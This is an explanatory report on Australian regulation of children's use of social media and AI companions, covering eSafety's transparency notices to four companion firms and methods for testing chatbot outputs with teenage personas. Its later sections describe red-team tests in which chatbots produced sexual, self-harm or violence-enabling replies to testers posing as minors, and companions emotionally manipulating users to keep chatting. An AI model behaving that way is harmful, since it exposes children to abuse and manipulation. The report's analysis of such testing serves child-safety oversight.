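The *JAMA Pediatrics* study suggests that little had changed by July. Of its 136 teenagers, 57 had lost an account and 60 had been asked to verify their age. Their daily use was similar to that of a group surveyed in February 2024. The sample is small and the two groups seem to have been different teenagers, so the comparison is weaker than the evaluation's. The study also covers only 14- and 15-year-olds, the children most likely to want an account and to pass for 16.

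eSafety's March update identified four failings that help to explain these results:

- Before the rule took effect, at least one platform invited users who had already said they were under 16 to take an age check. eSafety pointed out that platforms offering 14- and 15-year-olds a selfie check would have known that many would pass, since the national trial had found high error rates at those ages.
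- Some platforms allowed more than ten attempts at the same check, although good practice is no more than five.
- Some made it hard to report a child's account, and asked parents for proof such as a lawyer's letter.
- Most did not use independent age checks at or near sign-up, and some let a child who had entered their real birthdate try again with a false one within hours.

These figures are better evidence of how platforms implemented the rule than of whether it could work, because the platforms had never asked half of the remaining account holders for their age.

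### Investigations, court cases and stronger powers

In March 2026 eSafety was investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, and hoped to decide on enforcement by mid-year, but the investigations were still open at the end of July. On 19 August Commissioner Julie Inman Grant said enforcement action was likely, according to MLex (2026). Two months later Communications Minister Anika Wells said she expected legal action against all five. *Social media ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) quoted her as saying that the Commissioner was using her new powers "to prepare her case". No such case appears to have reached court by early December.

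Those powers come from the Online Safety Amendment (Strengthening Enforcement for the Social Media Minimum Age) Bill. Stanciuc (2026, *Australia moves to double Big Tech fines and arm its regulator*) reported on 29 June that the bill would double the maximum fine to A$99 million and let eSafety compel companies to hand over board minutes and internal emails. The House of Representatives passed it on 1 July (Digital Policy Alert, 2026, *House of Representatives passed Online Safety Amendment*).

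eSafety still described the bill as proposed legislation on 31 July, but it had evidently become law by 20 October. 凤凰网's *违反未成年社交媒体禁令，澳大利亚将起诉脸书等五大平台* (2026), a Chinese-language account of a Bloomberg interview with Wells, reported that the government had already doubled the maximum fine to A$109.2 million and given the Commissioner power to demand documents and to summon and question current and former employees.

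The higher figure probably reflects an increase in the value of a penalty unit, the amount that Australian law uses to set fines. AdNews' *eSafety Commissioner takes Telegram to court over pro-terror material* (2026) gave the maximum under the codes and standards in July as A$54.6 million, up from A$49.5 million. Both new figures are consistent with a penalty unit of A$364 instead of A$330. On these numbers, the maximum penalty for a company that fails to keep children off social media is now twice the maximum under the codes that govern chatbots.

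Platforms have also challenged the minimum age itself in court. eSafety noted in March that all ten platforms had promised to take steps to comply, including those that disputed their status or had challenged the law. EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts* (2026) reported that courts would hear legal challenges in November. The outcome is unclear.

### Whether children moved to companions

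A child who loses an Instagram account might turn to a chatbot for company. eSafety warned of something similar before Parliament passed the law. In a submission that Fraser and Griffiths quote, it said its primary concern was that children would move to services "with fewer safeguards".

The evaluation's before-and-after survey found no statistically significant change in how often children used AI chatbots, assistants or companions. The share who used messaging platforms at least daily rose from 40.5 to 52.3 per cent, and the share who played online games every day rose from 26.4 to 29.0 per cent. More children also used Pinterest and BeReal, two social apps that eSafety did not list as age-restricted. These increases may be a response to the rule or ordinary variation.

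The result on chatbots cannot settle the question, mainly because the survey asked about assistants and companions together, and far more children use assistants. If companion use had doubled over the summer, from 2 per cent to the 4 per cent that Herbert and colleagues found in early 2026, the combined figure might barely have changed, because many of the new companion users would already have been using an assistant. In a sample of 803, that increase would be about 16 children.

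Few children had much reason to move to companions. Only about 100 of the 803 children no longer had an account they had held before the rule, and most of them still used the platforms. Character.AI was also closing its open-ended chats to under-18s, so some children may have taken up companions while others lost access to them.

Herbert and colleagues asked about companions separately, but only once, after the minimum age took effect. eSafety's March update did not estimate how many children had moved to alternative services. According to Daily Excelsior's *Social media giants are not complying with under-16s social media ban*, downloads of RedNote, Yope and Lemon8 reportedly jumped after December 2025, but these are social apps, not companions.

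There is no good evidence on whether the minimum age pushed children towards companions. The evaluation may provide some. Its full sample is 4,121 children, its twelve-month survey was due in November and December 2026, and its researchers also plan to track smartphone use. Counting the companion apps on children's phones would be more useful than another survey question that groups these apps with ChatGPT.

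### A rule on accounts and a rule on outputs

The minimum age and the codes on chatbots protect children in different ways.

| | Social media minimum age | Age-Restricted Material Codes |
|---|---|---|
| Children covered | Under 16 | Under 18 |
| What the provider must control | Who has an account | Restricted material, or children's access to it |
| What a child may still do | View public material without logging in, or use a parent's account with permission | Chat with a companion that stays within the limits |
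| Main evidence of failure | Weak systems for finding and blocking underage accounts | Poor risk assessment, filters, testing or age checks |
| Stand-alone companion app | Usually outside the rule | Strictest duties if it can generate restricted material |

To enforce an account rule, eSafety has to prove that a platform's systems were unreasonable. The first year has also shown that regulators can learn little about how many children remain on a platform from the number of accounts removed. An account rule still looks easier to enforce than a content rule, because the regulator only has to establish whether an account exists, not whether a love scene is explicit enough for an R18+ rating.

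An account rule would also address harms that the codes don't cover, such as a companion pleading with a 14-year-old not to log off, because the provider would have to try to keep that child from having an account. The rule would probably have more effect on companions than on YouTube, since children can watch YouTube without logging in, while a companion usually needs an account to remember its user. But children would also lose access to harmless companions, and the rule would not protect 16-year-olds. Parliament chose instead to address the design of chatbots that foster dependence in the 2026 duty of care law.

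### Whether a ban discourages safer design

Critics argue that age limits remove a company's reason to make its service safe for children. A social network could give 14-year-olds private accounts, block messages from strangers and stop their feed after 20 minutes. It would still have to remove these users if social interaction was a significant purpose of the service and it kept a recommender feature. Once it officially had no users of that age, it would have little reason to pay for those protections. Children who stayed by claiming to be 16 would get the settings for older users. In the evaluation, more than a third of the children who still had accounts were in this position on at least one platform.

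During consultation on the 2025 Rules, some groups asked the government to exclude services that met a standard of safety. In June 2025, the Commissioner similarly recommended that the government consider making the rules reflect a service's risk of harm as well as its purpose, and excluding lower-risk services suitable for young children.

The government left both ideas to a review of the law, which must take place within two years of the minimum age taking effect. It said no platform is free from harm, and the minimum age complements the codes and other schemes, which would continue to play "a central role". On the day the rule began, eSafety's *Australia makes history with the social media minimum age* described the minimum age as one part of a broader approach, not a "silver bullet".

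That reply is partly right. Platforms still have duties under the codes towards the children who remain, including 16- and 17-year-olds, so they still have an incentive to protect those children. But the codes mostly concern harmful material, so they give a platform much less reason to design a calmer feed for 13-year-olds it is not allowed to admit. The March 2026 condition on features helps a little, because a network can escape the rule by removing its recommender and logged-in features. Making those features safer or switching them off by default does not exempt it.

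A regulator can push a service toward safer design while children stay on it, but it has to keep checking. eSafety considers Roblox, a gaming platform, to be outside the minimum age. Gascoyne and colleagues report that after months of pressure from eSafety, Roblox made nine safety commitments in September 2025, including private accounts by default for under-16s and no direct chat until users had completed an age estimate. eSafety remained concerned enough to announce in February 2026 that it would test whether Roblox had kept those commitments.

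Under the codes, a companion provider that builds good filters can keep its teenage users, which gives it a commercial reason to make its product safer. That may not be enough. Character.AI decided to close open-ended chats to under-18s more than four months before the codes on chatbots took effect, which suggests that a company may find it easier to exclude children than to make a companion safe for them.

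## What four companion companies told the regulator

eSafety ordered Character.AI and three smaller companion companies to explain how they protected children. Thirteen days later, in October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would close open-ended chats to under-18s. eSafety's summary of the four companies' answers, published in March 2026, describes the safeguards their services had before the codes on chatbots took effect, which in some cases were very few.

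### How a transparency notice works

The orders were transparency notices on the Basic Online Safety Expectations. According to eSafety's *Responses to transparency notices*, section 56(2) of the Online Safety Act allows one-off notices, which the four companies received, and section 49(2) allows periodic notices, which require reports at regular intervals.

A notice can cover any or all of the Expectations. According to eSafety's *Basic Online Safety Expectations*, these include making children's best interests a primary consideration when designing a service children are likely to use, and ensuring that people can use generative AI safely. eSafety can ask for details that a company would rarely volunteer, such as how many moderators it employs and which of its models have filters. eSafety publishes summaries so that researchers, journalists and the public can scrutinise the industry.

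Each notice has its own due date. eSafety can also make a milder information request, which gives the provider 30 days to answer. A provider that ignores the request risks only a public statement that it did not comply.

Ignoring a notice can lead to a fine, which eSafety put at up to A$825,000 a day in October 2025. An April 2026 briefing for a parliamentary hearing, released in eSafety's *Log 207 Document Set* (2026), gives the same maximum "per contravention". The two descriptions are consistent if each day without an answer is a separate contravention. The maximum fine for disobeying a direction to comply with a code is A$49.5 million, 60 times as much.

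The fine is only for failing to answer properly, so a company that truthfully reports having no safeguards has complied with the notice.

Enforcing even the duty to answer notices has been slow. By April 2026 eSafety had taken action over four notices to three companies. It fined X Corp A$610,500 and Telegram A$957,780, and formally warned Google for not answering some questions adequately. Telegram's answers arrived 160 days late. Neither X Corp nor Telegram paid, and the court case eSafety filed against X Corp in December 2023 was still running.

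### Which companies eSafety chose

eSafety sent the companion notices on 16 October 2025 to Character Technologies (Character.AI), Chai Research (Chai), Glimpse.AI (Nomi) and Chub AI. The questions covered child sexual exploitation and abuse material, self-harm and pornography, including sexual role-play, during July, August and September 2025.

According to a briefing for a meeting on 23 September, released in eSafety's *LOG 152 Document Set* (2026), Character.AI had already received a draft notice and a list of likely questions. It therefore had at least a week to make changes before the reporting period ended.

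eSafety described the four services as among the most popular companions with Australian children. That is true of Character.AI and Chai, but only 0.4 per cent of the children in eSafety's 2026 survey had ever used Chub AI and 0.3 per cent had used Nomi, or about eight and six children out of 1,950. Anima AI, which Herbert and colleagues found to be as widely used as Chai, did not receive a notice. eSafety did not yet have these figures when it chose the companies.

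eSafety gave two explanations for leaving out ChatGPT. First, a spokesperson told Reuters that eSafety was focusing on companions and that no industry code would cover ChatGPT until March 2026 (Kaye, 2025). The point about the code is weak, because the notices concern the Expectations and the same code would not cover the four companions until March either. The April briefing gives a more practical reason: sending a one-off notice to more than four companies delays the results. eSafety had earlier sent X a notice about terrorist material and Grok. X challenged it in a tribunal, which sent the decision back to eSafety.

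### The four services compared

The table describes the services as they were between July and September 2025, except for the survey figures, which date from early 2026. "New" child abuse material is material not yet in the databases companies use to recognise known images.

| | Character.AI | Chai | Nomi | Chub AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly users in Australia | Nearly 160,000 (June 2025) | Not given | Not given | Not given |
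| Children aged 10 to 17 who had ever used it | 5% | 1% in the March report, 2% in the final survey | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| Age checks | Self-declared age, app store rating or both | Same | Same | Same |
| Prompts checked for new child abuse material | On all models | Not on 22% of models; an outside partner checked another 11% | Not on 33% of models | Not on 44% of models; keyword list on the rest |
| Outputs checked for new child abuse material | On all relevant models | On all relevant models except one that a partner hosted | Not on 50% of models | On none |
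| Response to self-harm in prompts | Directed users to support | No referral, according to eSafety; the company's answers conflict | No referral | No detection and no action |
| Trust and safety staff | 37 | 6.5 | None, out of 7 staff | None |
| Models | 33% its own, 52% adapted commercial, 15% community | 44% its own, 56% commercial | 17% its own, 67% commercial, 17% community | All community |

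A community model is one that volunteers have adapted and shared on a site such as Hugging Face. A company that uses one may not know what material the model was trained on.

### Age checks and adult settings

Character.AI had a separate version for teenagers, with stricter filters, fewer characters and a notification after an hour of use. A 14-year-old could avoid all of this by entering a false birthdate. Chai and Chub AI let users switch adult material on and off. App store ratings did little to stop children, since Apple's age controls applied only if a parent had turned them on.

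When the companies discovered a user below their minimum age, three of them banned or suspended the account permanently. Chai took no action.

Chub AI reported that it had blocked all explicit companions for Australian users from July 2025. But until it left the country, Australians who searched for some companions saw a message that the law restricted the content, followed by "Please use a VPN", which would let them get around the block.

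### Filters

Chub AI had the weakest filters. It did not check outputs, and instead chose models that it believed were less likely to generate adult content. It also did not check prompts for self-harm or pornography on any model.

Nomi's position is harder to establish because eSafety's report gives contradictory figures. The text gives 17 per cent as the share of models on which Nomi did not check outputs for self-harm, but the description of the accompanying chart gives it as the share that Nomi did check. The figures for pornography conflict in the same way, so Nomi failed to check for it on either a third or two-thirds of its models. According to the text, Nomi's main proprietary model was among those it did not check for pornographic outputs.

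That detail matters more than the percentages, which are shares of models, not conversations, so a model that writes nearly every reply counts the same as an image tool that few people open. eSafety withheld the number of models each company used, but Nomi's percentages are all multiples of a sixth. Nomi may have had only six models, in which case each one accounts for about 17 percentage points.

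Chai used a reward model, which scores possible replies, to discourage harmful outputs from the models it hosted. It relied on a partner's checks on prompts for the model that partner hosted.

eSafety also asked for the error rate of each tool. Chub AI had none, and Nomi had stopped recording them. Chai rated its tools' error rates as high, medium or low, and Character.AI answered that its methods did not produce a single rate. It pointed to other measures, such as tests of how common harmful material was. The published summary therefore shows where the companies had filters but not how much those filters missed.

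Character.AI and Chai reported that they regularly red-team all their models, which means deliberately trying to make them produce harmful material. Nomi and Chub AI did this for only some models, and Chub AI made no changes as a result.

Three of the companies used customers' conversations to train later versions of their models. Without filtering, a model could learn from a sexual conversation with a child. Character.AI and Chai reported filtering this data for child abuse material, self-harm and pornography. Nomi reported checking only for child abuse material and self-harm. Chub AI did not train on its users' chats.

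### Responses to self-harm

Character.AI directed users to support if their messages matched a list of terms about suicide or self-harm. In its teenage version, it also ran a classifier over the replies. A list of terms can miss a teenager who hints at suicide without using the listed words.

eSafety found that the other three companies did not refer users to support. For Chai, however, the same report includes an answer that appears to contradict this. Chai stated that when it detected an intention to self-harm, it switched to a different model that offered "resources and de-escalation". eSafety did not explain the conflict. Chai may have been describing a system that it was still introducing, or eSafety may not have counted a chatbot's own advice as a referral.

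None of the companies used sentiment analysis, which classifies the emotional tone of messages and can show when a conversation is turning dark. Chai called it "a technically inappropriate tool for fiction storytelling" and said it looked for the user's intention instead. This objection is reasonable, because a happy author can write a bleak horror story. Nomi argued that a well-trained language model already detects distress and responds with empathy. That is much harder to accept as a safeguard, because Nomi offered no evidence that its model did so reliably and had no staff dedicated to checking.

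### Responses to child abuse material

Companies with weaker filters sometimes responded more strongly to what they detected. When Chub AI detected child abuse images in prompts, it removed them, reported them to an enforcement authority, warned the user that the behaviour was criminal and deleted the account. Nomi suspended users for seven days if they repeatedly tried to generate such material, which eSafety considered an inappropriate response to something unlawful.

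Character.AI banned or suspended users if new child abuse material appeared in a reply, but not if it appeared only in their prompts. It reported known material in prompts to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a US organisation that receives such reports, but did not report new material in prompts. Neither Chai nor Nomi said it reported any child abuse material to the authorities.

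The answers on child abuse material may be the most serious legally, because the Unlawful Material Standard had applied to companion services since December 2024. eSafety noted that the standard required them to report both known and new material.

The companies also counted complaints, from users or others, that they had confirmed as breaches of their terms. The figures are worldwide and cover three months:

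| Subject | Character.AI | Chai | Nomi | Chub AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pornography | 3,164 | 504 | 0 | Not in its terms |
| Child abuse material | 1,527 | 8 | 2 | 47 |
| Self-harm | 642 | 28 | 2 | Not in its terms |

These figures do not show which services are more dangerous. Character.AI banned more users, but it also had far more of them. Chub AI's terms did not mention pornography or self-harm, so it had no breaches to confirm. All 47 of its reports came from outside experts, known as trusted flaggers, and concerned drawings.

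### What the companies changed

**Chub AI** withdrew from Australia on 1 October, 15 days before eSafety sent its notice, according to the April briefing. It did so by blocking Australian IP addresses. eSafety's March statement had instead presented the withdrawal as a change since the October notices. eSafety was already discussing the Expectations with the company when it left, so pressure from the regulator probably contributed. The code for stand-alone chatbots, registered three weeks before the withdrawal, gave the company another reason to leave. eSafety still sent the notice because Chub AI could have returned.

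**Character.AI** made the largest change, mostly because of pressure in the United States. According to the September briefing, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, was investigating seven chatbot companies including Character.AI, and the parents of a second teenager had sued Character.AI over their child's death. Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*, reported that after several such lawsuits the company would end teenagers' chats by 25 November. Its age checks also began in the United States, and PiunikaWeb (2025) found that they were not yet available elsewhere in late November.

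It is unclear when Australian teenagers lost access to chats. eSafety's guide for families, *Character.AI*, gives 25 November 2025, while its March report gives early 2026. The company may have first removed chats for users who said they were under 18, and only later begun checking everyone else's age. Teenagers could still make videos and stories with characters. Age checks arrived in Australia shortly before 9 March, which fits the timetable of the codes better than that of the notice.

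**Chai** told eSafety that "as of March 8th, 2026" it no longer offered free access in Australia. The codes took effect the next day, which strongly suggests that they prompted the change. Requiring a paid subscription may keep out children who cannot pay, but it does not establish a user's age, and a teenager with a debit card could still subscribe. Chai also improved its reporting system and began redirecting some harmful prompts.

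**Nomi** added a hidden instruction to every character to reject child abuse material and encouragement of self-harm. It told eSafety that it had improved its detection of both and promised "further age assurance functionality", but the published summary doesn't include a date. eSafety's questions could plausibly have prompted the new instruction, because they exposed these gaps, but Nomi could equally have been preparing for the codes.

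According to a Reuters review summarised by Dear Hueman, nine of the 50 most popular text-based AI products had introduced or announced age checks, and another 11 had blanket filters or planned to block Australians. Three of the four companies that received notices (Character.AI, Nomi and Chub AI) had taken one of these steps, compared with 20 of the 50 products. The higher rate is consistent with the notices having some effect, but the comparison is rough because four companies are too few to show an effect and eSafety did not choose them at random.

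### How much the answers prove

eSafety did not test the products or independently verify the companies' answers. It expects companies to tell the truth, and a false answer is a legal risk, but neither guarantees accuracy. The admissions are more credible than the assurances. Nomi had little to gain by falsely reporting that it had no safety staff. Character.AI had an obvious interest in reporting that it filtered every model, and outsiders would have to test the product to know how well that worked.

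The answers also describe safeguards, not what children saw. In March eSafety announced that popular AI companions were "failing to protect" Australian children from sexually explicit content, and the answers do show that basic protections were missing. But the companies did not provide sample conversations or estimate how many children had received such material, and eSafety's survey cannot be used to link harmful replies to these four products.

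Only 8 per cent of the Australian children surveyed had used an AI companion. The Sydney Morning Herald's *The AI Chatbots ‘Entrapping’ Australian Children Through Sexual Content* (2026) reported that almost 80 per cent used companion bots, but the survey's 79 per cent figure included assistants such as ChatGPT. The Herald asked all four companies for comment and none replied, so their answers to eSafety are their main public defence. Kaye reported that Character.AI had asked the court to dismiss the US lawsuit over the death of a 14-year-old and had pointed to features such as pop-ups with a suicide helpline.

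The summary may also be out of date. It covers three months that ended more than five months before the codes took effect, and a company could have replaced its models and filters since then. eSafety appears not to have published a fuller version. The publication it promised for May 2026 was its survey of children, which appeared in August.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in the United States on 12 October 2026 and put its assets up for sale, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported that 42 state attorneys general had moved to block the sale because of concerns about children's data. By their count, 2.1 million of Character.AI's American accounts belonged to minors.

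On 2 December Character.AI named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, backed by a New York investment firm, as the winning bidder for the app and its models. According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the buyer has committed to maintaining safety standards, and under-18s' accounts and data will not transfer. A court was due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December. The promise about children's data depends on Character.AI knowing which users are children. If it has mistaken a 15-year-old for an adult, that child's chats could pass to the buyer.

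## Testing whether a chatbot's outputs comply

The four companies told eSafety which filters they had, but not how often those filters failed. Someone has to talk to the chatbots to find that out. A useful test has to estimate how often the chatbot fails and under what conditions, because a single bad reply does not prove a breach of the codes.

### Why outputs are harder to inspect than posts

An inspector can search a social network for self-harm videos, and a colleague can usually open the same video an hour later. An AI companion's reply to a child appears only in their private chat, where nobody else can search for it. Unless the child saves a screenshot or reports the reply, no one outside the company is likely to learn of it.

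The chatbot may also never give the same reply again. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text and usually picks among the likely ones partly at random, so the same message can get a refusal on one run and an explicit scene on the next. If eSafety tries a complainant's message and gets a harmless answer, the complaint may still be accurate.

A chatbot's answer also depends on earlier conversation, because the model receives the recent chat, the character's description and often some saved memories with each new message. A character may therefore answer the same question differently after a month of romance than on the first day. An app with thousands of user-written characters has far more combinations of character and conversation than anyone could test.

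Companies change their chatbots without notice. They replace models, rewrite hidden instructions and adjust filters, sometimes for only some users. A test result therefore applies only to the version the tester used, on that date and with those settings, so a careful tester records all of these along with the full transcript.

### How a tester proceeds

Researchers cannot ethically ask real children to test whether an app will send them sexual material, so an adult or another language model plays the child. The tester invents a persona with an age, a home life and a reason for using the app, then opens a new account for it. A test of the Australian rules should use an account in Australia, because some companies apply different restrictions there.

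How the tester reveals the persona's age determines what the test measures. Registering the account to a 15-year-old tests the version meant for teenagers, while registering it to an adult and then mentioning being in Year 9 tests whether the provider notices and reacts. Age checks complicate both designs, because a 30-year-old tester who takes a selfie check will probably be classed as an adult, whatever the persona's age. Testing chats with a self-declared teenager is also of little use for an app that no longer lets such users chat.

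In a scripted conversation, the tester sends the same messages in the same order to every product. This makes results comparable between companies and between versions of one model, but the fourth message may make no sense if the third reply was unexpected. In an unscripted conversation, the tester responds as the persona would. This can reveal behaviour that nobody thought to test for, such as a character pleading with the user to stay, but the result depends on the tester's persistence and imagination. A language model playing the teenager can hold thousands of unscripted conversations cheaply, although it may not write much like a teenager.

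The tester repeats each conversation many times, each time with a new account or a cleared memory, because the chatbot's answers are partly random and one run reveals little about it.

Before starting, the tester also writes a scoring rule that defines a failure and specifies whether to score each reply, each whole conversation or each user. For Rosewood, the invented romance app, a rule based on the codes might pass a kiss and fail a detailed description of sex. For anything between the two, the grader has to guess how the Classification Board would rate similar content in a film. Pleading with a user not to log off would pass because the codes do not restrict it.

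### Who grades the replies

Ideally, two people grade each conversation independently, without knowing which product it came from. Their rate of agreement can be misleading when failures are rare. Suppose two graders read 200 conversations. They both fail 10 and both pass 180, and each fails another five that the other passes. They agree on 95 per cent of the conversations, but on only half of the 20 that at least one of them failed.

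Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance. Each grader failed 7.5 per cent of the conversations, so chance would produce agreement on about 86.1 per cent. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which here is (95 − 86.1) ÷ (100 − 86.1), or about 0.64. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Many researchers would accept 0.64, but a company facing a penalty would almost certainly ask about the ten conversations on which the graders disagreed.

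Large tests need a model to do most of the grading. Suppose 10,000 conversations include 50 real failures, and the grading model catches 90 per cent of them while wrongly flagging 2 per cent of the rest. It flags 45 real failures and 199 harmless conversations, so fewer than one flag in five is correct. People therefore have to read the flagged conversations before anyone publishes a failure rate. They should also read a random sample of the unflagged conversations, because the model missed five failures.

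### Published tests with teenage personas

Two of the better-known tests appeared in medical journals. In *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents* (2025), Andrew Clark, an American psychiatrist, posed as distressed teenagers and asked chatbots to support bad ideas, such as dropping out of school or pursuing a relationship with an older teacher. In *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* (2025), Brewster and colleagues presented chatbots with teenage emergencies involving self-harm, sexual assault and drug use.

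Campaign groups ran the other three tests. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) tested ChatGPT while posing as 13-year-olds for *Fake Friend* (2025). ParentsTogether Action and the Heat Initiative, two American child-safety groups, used Character.AI accounts registered to children for *Darling Please Come Back Soon* (2025). In *Killer Apps* (2026), CCDH and the broadcaster CNN posed as teenage boys planning violent attacks.

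| Test | Products | What the testers did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark | 10 therapy, companion and general-purpose bots | Put six harmful proposals to each | Bots endorsed 19 of 60 (32%) |
| Brewster and colleagues | 25 companions and general-purpose chatbots | Held three conversations with each | Companions responded appropriately about 22% of the time, general-purpose chatbots about 83% |
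| *Fake Friend* | ChatGPT | Sent 60 prompts, 20 times each | 53% of 1,200 replies were harmful |
| *Darling Please Come Back Soon* | Character.AI | Chatted for 50 hours with 50 characters | 669 harmful interactions |
| *Killer Apps* | 10 chatbots, including Character.AI and Replika | Asked for help that an attacker could use | Eight of the 10 usually helped |

These percentages are not comparable, because each test defined failure differently. Clark counted cases where a chatbot explicitly endorsed a bad idea. Brewster and colleagues asked whether a reply was appropriate in an emergency, so a chatbot could fail by offering no help. The campaign groups counted harmful content or interactions, which they defined broadly.

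None of these tests applied the Australian standard. Advice to drop out of school, for example, is not restricted material. The prompts about self-harm and eating disorders in *Fake Friend* come close to the codes' definition of self-harm material, but drug use, the report's other main subject, is not one of the five kinds of restricted material. The campaigners classed 296 of the 669 Character.AI interactions as grooming or sexual exploitation, and some of these would probably count as restricted material. They classed 173 as emotional manipulation, most of which would probably fall outside the codes.

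The gap between companions and general-purpose chatbots is the most useful result for Australia. Brewster and colleagues tested both with the same emergencies, so differences in scoring rules cannot explain the gap. It is also far too large to attribute to chance, though three conversations per product are too few to rank the companions.

Clark's total gives only a rough estimate of how often the bots fail. If the 60 answers were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 21 to 44 per cent, but it should be wider because every bot received the same six proposals. Six answers are also too few to estimate any one bot's failure rate precisely. A bot that opposed all six proposals could still have a true failure rate of up to 39 per cent.

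*Fake Friend* has the best design for measuring randomness, because its testers repeated every prompt 20 times. But they ran the repeats through OpenAI's interface for software developers, which did not apply the settings of a teenager's ChatGPT account. The 53 per cent figure therefore describes the model more than the product a 13-year-old would have used. The testers also wrote the prompts to elicit harmful answers, so the figure does not measure how much of what ChatGPT tells teenagers is harmful. If one in 1,000 of a teenager's messages resembled those prompts, a 53 per cent failure rate on them would make about one reply in 1,900 harmful.

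The Character.AI test used long conversations in the app itself, which is closer to how teenagers use a companion. Its headline rate of one harmful interaction every five minutes is accurate (3,000 minutes divided by 669 harmful interactions is about 4.5). But a rate per minute depends on how fast the tester types and where the tester leads the conversation, and it can't be converted into a failure rate per reply without the total number of replies.

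All five tests describe products that have since changed. For example, Character.AI no longer offers teenagers open-ended chats, and OpenAI has replaced the model that CCDH tested. No similar Australian test done since the codes took effect in March 2026 appears to have been published, so there is no independent estimate of how often a companion now sends restricted material to a child in Australia.

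### What a clean result proves

Suppose a tester holds 300 independent conversations with Rosewood's default version and finds no failures. If the true failure rate were 1 per cent, the chance of finding none would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 4.9 per cent. The tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 1 per cent. Dividing three by the number of conversations gives nearly the same upper limit.

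If each of Rosewood's 10,000 or so users under 18 had one conversation a day, and those conversations resembled the test, these would be the limits:

| Conversations tested without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures a day still possible at Rosewood |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 487 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 99 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

One failure in 300 test conversations would raise the upper limit on the estimated failure rate to about 1.6 per cent. To rule out a failure rate of one in 1,000, a regulator would need about 3,000 conversations without a failure for each version of the app. Without a figure for "very low", a company that wants to stay out of the high impact category cannot work out how many conversations it needs to test.

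Whether the conversations are independent matters as much as how many there are. If the tester ran each of ten scripts 30 times, runs of the same script would tend to pass or fail together. With a moderate correlation of 0.2 between those runs, the 300 conversations would provide about as much information as 44 independent ones, and the highest plausible failure rate would be nearer 7 per cent. Adding new scripts and personas therefore usually provides more information than repeating existing ones.

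A failure rate per reply can also understate the risk in a long conversation, because each reply is another chance to fail. If each reply has a 0.1 per cent chance of failing and failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure in 200 replies is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18 per cent.

Replies in a real chat are not independent, because the model receives its own earlier replies as part of the conversation. Once a character has begun an explicit scene, its next reply is likely to continue it, so failures cluster. Suppose a fifth of the replies fail in one conversation in 200, and none fail in the rest. The average failure rate is still 0.1 per cent per reply, but only 0.5 per cent of conversations contain a failure, instead of the 18 per cent expected if replies were independent. Each affected child would receive about 40 restricted replies.

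Long conversations can also be riskier than the short ones that testers usually hold. If each of the first 100 replies has a 0.1 per cent chance of failing and each of the next 100 has a 1 per cent chance, about two-thirds of 200-reply conversations will include at least one failure. A tester who stopped after 20 replies would measure only the lower rate. Testers should therefore report how many conversations failed and how long the conversations were, as well as the failure rate per reply.

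Checking whether a model update has reduced failures takes even larger samples. A tester needs about 2,300 conversations with each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 2 to 1 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Software can run that many conversations, but a small team of human testers would need months, and the company might have changed the model again by then.

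### What eSafety can test now

eSafety can already open an account and chat with a companion, as any adult can. It can also ask providers for their own test results. It does not appear to have published a systematic conversation test of any companion.

In a November 2026 statement marking her ten years in the role, Commissioner Julie Inman Grant called for regulators to have stronger technical skills and powers to examine platforms and AI systems independently, according to Telecompaper's *eSafety Commissioner calls for greater technical scrutiny of online platforms*. She argued that company policies and assurances are not enough to show whether safeguards work.

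The duty of care law passed that month should provide some of those powers. The fullest public description of them is in the 8 September exposure draft of the Parliament of Australia's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), which the government released for comment. The draft would let eSafety and approved researchers use a "sock puppet identity", meaning a false or fictitious identity, on an online service. They could open accounts, record what they see and test how the service responds. They could contact other users only as far as necessary to keep the account open.

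The draft would allow this despite any contract or other Australian law, so a provider could not stop a test by banning false accounts in its terms of use. It would also protect good-faith testers from civil lawsuits.

The draft would expressly permit only eSafety to generate material, including with AI. This could matter because every test of a companion generates material. A university researcher could argue that permission to test a service's "response to actions" covers the chatbot's replies, and the list of permitted activities is not exhaustive. But a cautious ethics committee might ask why the draft gives eSafety a separate permission if researchers don't need one.

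Criminal law is a bigger obstacle. An explicit reply to a persona aged 15 could amount to a sexual description of a child, which may be a crime to produce or possess even if no real child exists. The draft does not let eSafety generate illegal material. It keeps a defence for people who act in good faith solely to help eSafety perform its functions under Part 9 of the Online Safety Act, which deals with unlawful and age-restricted material. But the new duty and the testing powers are outside Part 9, so on a literal reading the defence may not cover a test of whether a provider meets the duty. Sexual role-play with teenagers is one of the harms eSafety most wants to detect, and its testers would need to know whether they were protected before they began.

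### Data, documents and outside researchers

Testing with personas shows what a chatbot might say to a child, but researchers need real conversations, or statistics drawn from them, to learn what it has said. The Parliament of Australia draft would allow the government to make rules requiring providers to share data with approved researchers. These rules would cover the types of data, fees, privacy and conflicts of interest. Researchers would get no data through the scheme until the government makes the rules. Companion chats are also among the most sensitive data researchers could request. A provider could reduce the privacy risk by running the researchers' scoring rule on its own computers and releasing only totals, but outsiders would then need some way to check the work.

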